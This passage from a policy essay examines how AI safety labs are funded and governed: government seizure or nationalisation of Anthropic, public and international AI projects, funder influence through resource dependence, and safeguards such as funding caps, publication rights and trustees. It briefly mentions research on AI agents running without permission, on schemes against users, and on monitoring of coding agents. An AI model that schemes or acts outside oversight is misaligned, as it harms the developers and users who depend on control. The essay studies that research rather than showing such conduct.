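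The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation". At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was aiming for before its public offering, 51% of the company would have cost $714 billion. But the trustees and the founders' company hold their power through two special classes of stock that carry no claim on Anthropic's profits. Porcaro suggests that the government might seize only these controlling shares. A court might price them far below $1.4 trillion, though probably not at zero.

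The plan could easily fail. Engineers could quit. Shareholders would sue, and a president who acted without Congress could lose, as Harry Truman did in 1952 after seizing the country's steel mills. The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the company would still owe its computing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. If the government stopped selling Claude to concentrate on safety, taxpayers would have to cover those bills.

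Officials have less drastic options. Deutscher (June 2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that Washington might become a shareholder. At Anthropic, ordinary shares would give the government little control. The Defense Production Act might let the government give a lab orders without owning it, but Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that this depends on what the government demands and that the law's ambiguities help both sides.

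### Proposals for a public project

The best-known national proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The commission wanted the government to give AI and cloud companies multi-year contracts, so the proposal was closer to an anchor order than to a government lab.

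Others want public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have argued for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replies that the state would do better as a referee that also provides controlled settings for companies to test new tools. A government that owned a frontier lab would have a conflict of interest in judging that lab's rivals, and companies might stop showing their unreleased models to government testers.

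Proposals for an international AI project often use CERN as their example. Its members share the costs roughly in proportion to national income, and each has a vote on its council. CERN's annual budget would cover less than a month of a frontier lab's spending, so an AI version would need far larger contributions. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure international facility that would be the only place allowed to develop AI beyond a set limit.

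### Power, racing and delay

The risk of concentrated power is the best reason not to build a government lab. Ackerman is right that a few company executives already have a great deal of power, and voters can at least remove a president. But a president who wants to use AI against citizens currently has to find a company willing to supply it, and Anthropic's refusal in February made such a disagreement public. If the head of a government lab refused, the president could dismiss them immediately. Hart and colleagues count the power to dismiss a disloyal general in favour of public armies, but that power doesn't protect citizens when the president is the one abusing it.

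A shared international body would be safer in this respect, because no single country's leader could give it orders. The country hosting its computers could still seize them in a crisis. Storing the model at one site and requiring codes from several governments to run it would reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

A national project could also make other countries race harder. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals would respond to an American Manhattan Project for AI, possibly by sabotaging it. Supporters can reply that merging a country's developers would end the race among them and let the combined lab slow down when it had a lead. That works only if the government merges or restrains the companies. If it just adds a public lab to the existing ones, it creates one more competitor. The proposed consortium avoids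 this with its worldwide limit, but the US and China would have to agree to the limit and let others check their data centres.

Critics also doubt that governments can manage such fast-moving work. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even state ownership in the name of safety. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample to the critics' doubt, since it produced a bomb within three years of the Army taking charge in 1942, largely by paying universities and companies to run its sites. But it had wartime powers and no private competitors, and its total cost, more than $30 billion in today's money, would fund a frontier lab for little more than a year.

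Slowness would matter less in a public lab that didn't have to compete at the frontier. A lab that trained smaller research models instead would cost roughly three to six times the AI Security Institute's basic budget. Its scientists could train models with deliberate flaws, publish the training data and test whether other researchers' tools found the flaws, all without a company's permission. They would still need to study the newest commercial models, because some dangers may appear only in more capable systems.

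## What can stop a funder from changing a lab's work?

A lab can best protect its work from a funder's influence by getting money in advance and having several unrelated funders. Contract clauses and charters help less, because a lab that can't survive without a funder may not dare to use them. If a lab has no other way to pay its scientists, a funder can have almost as much influence over their work as a government that owns the lab and can tell them what to study.

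### Where a funder's power comes from

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out what is now called resource dependence theory. It starts from the idea that an organisation's surroundings consist mostly of other organisations, each with its own aims. One of them gains power over a lab by controlling something the lab needs. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, this power is greater when the resource is important, the supplier has discretion over who gets it, and few others can supply it. The resource is often money, but it can also be information or access.

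A lab can also have power over its funder, for example when a ministry relies on the lab's tests. Outside funding can also shift power within the lab. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that influence goes to the people best able to deal with outside demands. In a lab that depends on contracts, those are the people who know the agency and write the proposals, so they may come to choose the research without the agency asking for anything.

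In *More than a Metaphor* (2013), Wry, Cobb and Aldrich examined every article in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011. Most mentioned it only in passing. Researchers who tested the theory's predictions, on subjects such as mergers and shared board members, largely confirmed them. But those predictions concern how companies manage their dependence on others, so the results are only indirect evidence of how funders affect research.

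### Two labs lose the same contract

Suppose two safety labs each have a $4 million-a-year contract with the same agency, and the agency cancels both. Each lab spends $500,000 per person per year and holds reserves worth six months of spending.

| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $80 million | $5 million |
| Share from the contract | 5% | 80% |
| Staff | 160 | 10 |
| Jobs the contract paid for | 8 | 8 |
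| Reserves | $40 million | $2.5 million |
| Time until reserves run out, with no cuts | 10 years | 7.5 months |

If an agency ends a contract that pays for eight people, a large lab can move them to other projects, but a small lab has to replace the money within months or lay off most of its staff. A large lab could therefore refuse at little risk if the agency asked it to drop an embarrassing paper, while a small lab's director would have to weigh the paper against eight colleagues' jobs.

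The share of income is only part of the story, because a lab also needs to know how long it would take to find another funder:

reserves needed, in months of spending = share of income × months to replace it

If the small lab could replace the contract in three months, it would need 2.4 months of reserves. If replacing it took 18 months, as long as the Pentagon took to vet Anthropic for classified work, the lab would need 14.4 months of reserves. The large lab would need less than one month of reserves even if replacement took 18 months.

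A funder's discretion also matters, and public funders often have a lot of it. In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research (Babina, He and colleagues, *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, 2023). A minister could easily give the same reason for cutting AI safety funding, since AI companies spend much more than governments do.

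### How much does it cost to move a scientist?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also sets aside money for calls for proposals on topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how scientists responded to these calls. Myers measured how closely each call resembled a scientist's earlier papers, and accounted for scientists considering how many rivals would apply.

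Funders had to offer a scientist about four times as much expected funding to change topic by one standard deviation, a fairly small change. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The virologist would need roughly the fourfold increase to choose the vaccine against the HIV relative.

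Similarity to past work mattered far more than the size of the budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

AI labs are probably easier to redirect than these scientists. A biomedical instrument can cost more than $100,000 and suit only one kind of work, whereas a rented chip can run almost any experiment. Myers's scientists could also keep applying for ordinary grants in their own fields, which the small lab may not be able to do. A lab can also hire new people for each contract instead of redirecting its existing staff.

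### Replacing public money with company money

Babina and colleagues studied what happened when federal funding for a narrow research field temporarily fell by at least 40%. They followed about 18,000 people paid from research grants at 22 US universities between 2001 and 2017, and linked them to patents, publications and tax records. They compared people in the affected fields with people who had never faced such a cut, controlling for changes within each department.

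| Outcome | Change after a federal cut |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that had any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15%, mostly basic and highly cited work |
| Chance of being named on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down by about 80% of the average |

Having less money could explain some of these changes, but not the rise in patents. Babina and colleagues think the terms of the new funding were the most important cause. Federal grants usually left researchers free to publish or start a company, while industry contracts gave the sponsor broad rights over the results. More than 40% of the patents that went to private companies went to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

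The study doesn't show that public money is harmless to a safety lab. Its federal money came mostly as grants with few conditions. A Pentagon contract with set deliverables and restrictions on publication might affect a lab more the way company sponsorship does. The professors in the study also had university posts to fall back on, so a funding cut of the same size could do more damage at an independent lab.

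### Open and narrow competitions

From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small companies at the same time. It specified what it wanted in conventional competitions and let companies suggest their own ideas in open ones. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) uses records going back to 2003 to compare companies that narrowly won a competition with companies that narrowly lost it. The two groups were probably similar beforehand, so later differences between them are likely to come from the award.

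Open awards led to more commercial innovation and to the military adopting more of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they made a company more likely to win another award from the same programme. Open competitions also attracted different companies, which might have explained the result. Howell and colleagues checked this in several ways, including by looking at companies that had applied to both kinds of competition, and still found a benefit from openness.

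Safety labs could face the same lock-in. An agency that specifies every task may end up with a lab that is good at winning its contracts but has few ideas of its own. The benefit of open awards is harder to reproduce for safety labs, because commercial success is a poor measure of safety research and pursuing it might even draw a lab into selling products. An agency can't easily tell from sales or adoption whether a lab has learned something important about deception in AI models.

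### When a lab ought to change direction

Some of the changes funders want would improve a lab's work. A lab's founders may have misjudged which dangers matter most, and people who have spent years on a method have reasons to keep believing in it. An agency that funds dozens of labs can see which problems nobody is studying.

NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls for proposals to fill gaps in research. Thomas Insel, who ran the National Institute of Mental Health, said that one purpose of the calls was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity may have more than made up for the extra cost of getting them to change topics.

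Members of Congress also influence these choices by asking the NIH for research on particular diseases, often after advocacy groups lobby them. The lobbying tends to be heavier for diseases that do more harm and where the science is more promising, so the result can be reasonable. AI safety has less lobbying from people who have already been harmed.

A lab can also correct itself, as METR did without being owned or run by a public agency. METR is a non-profit, funded mainly by donations, that studies whether developers are losing control of advanced AI agents. It began by measuring what agents could do, and more recently it has also studied whether they might take actions that nobody intended and whether anyone would notice.

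An agency can reasonably choose which questions to fund before the work starts. It has a much weaker case for changing the question once early results look bad, or for holding back a paper that embarrasses a minister. Safeguards should mainly prevent this later interference.

### Caps, advance payment and reserves

A cap limits the share of income a lab accepts from any one funder. If the cap is 20%, losing one funder removes at most a fifth of its income. Suppose five funders pay 20% each and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the lab has a 41% chance of losing at least one, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all five. If all five are agencies that answer to the same president, the chance of losing all five could be 10%.

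A cap on the share of a lab's funding that can come from any one funder prevents a single funder from closing the lab, but not a group of funders who act together. It also slows growth. Under a 20% cap, a lab with $8 million from other sources could accept only $2 million from a new funder, even if the funder offered $10 million without conditions. A new lab with only one funder can't meet the cap.

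METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would take such donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the money came to less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but it accepts money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents a diverse group of funders as a way for FAR.AI, another safety research organisation, to stay independent.

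Epoch AI relies more on disclosure. Its *Support us* page lists work for Anthropic, xAI and the British government, among others. Disclosure lets readers judge the conflict of interest, but it does not prevent a customer from hiring someone else.

Multi-year funding protects a lab from a sudden cut. In the study by Babina and colleagues, all the effects came from researchers who had not won an award recently, which suggests that a current grant gave the others time to adjust. But a promise of multi-year funding protects a lab much less than money it has already received. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the US government can end an ordinary contract whenever it finds this convenient. If it cancelled a three-year, $12 million contract after six months, a lab paid quarterly might have received $2 million. A lab paid in full at the start would have all $12 million,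 unless the contract let the government reclaim some of it.

Even if a funder pays in full, the lab still has to think about renewal. In the third year, its managers will start to wonder what the funder wants next. A lab with three grants that end in different years has to worry about renewing only one at a time.

Reserves let a lab turn down bad terms while it looks for other money. They can't replace a funder permanently, and they are slow to build from contract research. A lab that saved 5% of its spending each year would need ten years to save enough for six months, and SRI International has rarely had even 5% to spare. Unrestricted donations are a better source because the lab can decide to save them.

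### The right to publish

A contract can give a lab the right to publish its results after a short review for errors and secrets. This stops a funder from vetoing a paper it dislikes, but the lab may still soften the paper to keep the relationship. METR's experience shows how this can happen even without payment.

In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used them. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to get a company's approval before publishing. This time the companies could remove their own confidential information but could not block the report.

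METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges limits to this independence. Until it approved the release of its information, any company could withdraw without the public knowing. METR also says its need for good working relationships affected its judgement, including how often it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

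METR stands by those conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But its account fits resource dependence theory well. METR needs access to unreleased models for this work, and only the developer can grant it, at its complete discretion. METR also receives free use of the companies' models. Refusing their cash therefore removes only one of the ways they might influence it. A law requiring developers to give evaluators access would do more, because a company could no longer end the relationship by itself.

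### The right to refuse

A lab can also reserve the right to refuse certain uses of its work, so that a funder can't claim the lab agreed to everything at the start. This is weak protection against a government, which often acts on its own interpretation of the clause before discussing it with the lab.

Under ordinary US procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek compensation afterwards. Agreements like those the Pentagon signed with frontier developers contain only the dispute procedures the two sides negotiated. Tillipman points out that a lab may be unable to withdraw even if it has the right to. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

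The protection a contract gives a lab also depends on its wording. OpenAI's amended Pentagon agreement says its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. If an analyst looking for foreign spies also gets a list of Americans' movements, the two sides could disagree about whether that was intentional. OpenAI says it can also enforce its limits technically, because it runs the models in its own cloud and controls access. That could stop a forbidden use immediately, which a lawsuit can't. But a buyer may refuse these controls. In early 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

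A lab that only does research can more easily stop a funder from changing its work. Its contract can list the work it will do and require the lab's written consent to any addition. An agency that wanted cyberattack research from a lab hired to study deception would then have to negotiate a new contract. The agency could still offer enough money to get the lab to agree.

### Trustees and charters

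Independent trustees address a different danger, that investors or donors will replace a lab's leaders with more compliant ones. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's board and can remove the directors they elect. Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Under a trustee arrangement, an investor could buy a large stake in a lab without gaining control of its board. But trustees can't supply money. If a lab's only funder threatened to leave, even an independent board might accept the funder's terms to keep the lab open. Trustees also get much of their information from managers, so they may not hear about a small concession made during contract talks.

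Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users or developers, has a weaker safeguard. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other concerns (Apollo Research, 2026). The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, it will have two such directors. They can object and ask awkward questions, but the other directors can outvote them.

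A public-benefit charter protects directors who give up profit for the organisation's stated purpose, because shareholders would have more trouble arguing that the directors owed them the highest possible return. But a broad purpose can justify very different choices. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which its directors could cite to justify either accepting or refusing a military contract.

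Apollo's history shows that a charter can leave a lab a lot of room to change. Apollo operated as a non-profit until January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It raised money from investors and set up a team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo argued that it couldn't meet the growing demand for its work as a non-profit, and that safety tools needed to reach many more users. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and governance work.

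These products may well make AI safer, so selling them isn't necessarily mission drift. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced a Washington office in response to increased demand from US officials, with a focus on scheming and loss of control, which are close to Apollo's original purpose. The harder test will come if a developer that buys Apollo's monitoring software also asks it to evaluate a new model. Apollo could then lose that customer over an unfavourable finding, and neither its charter nor a minority of mission directors could replace the lost sales.
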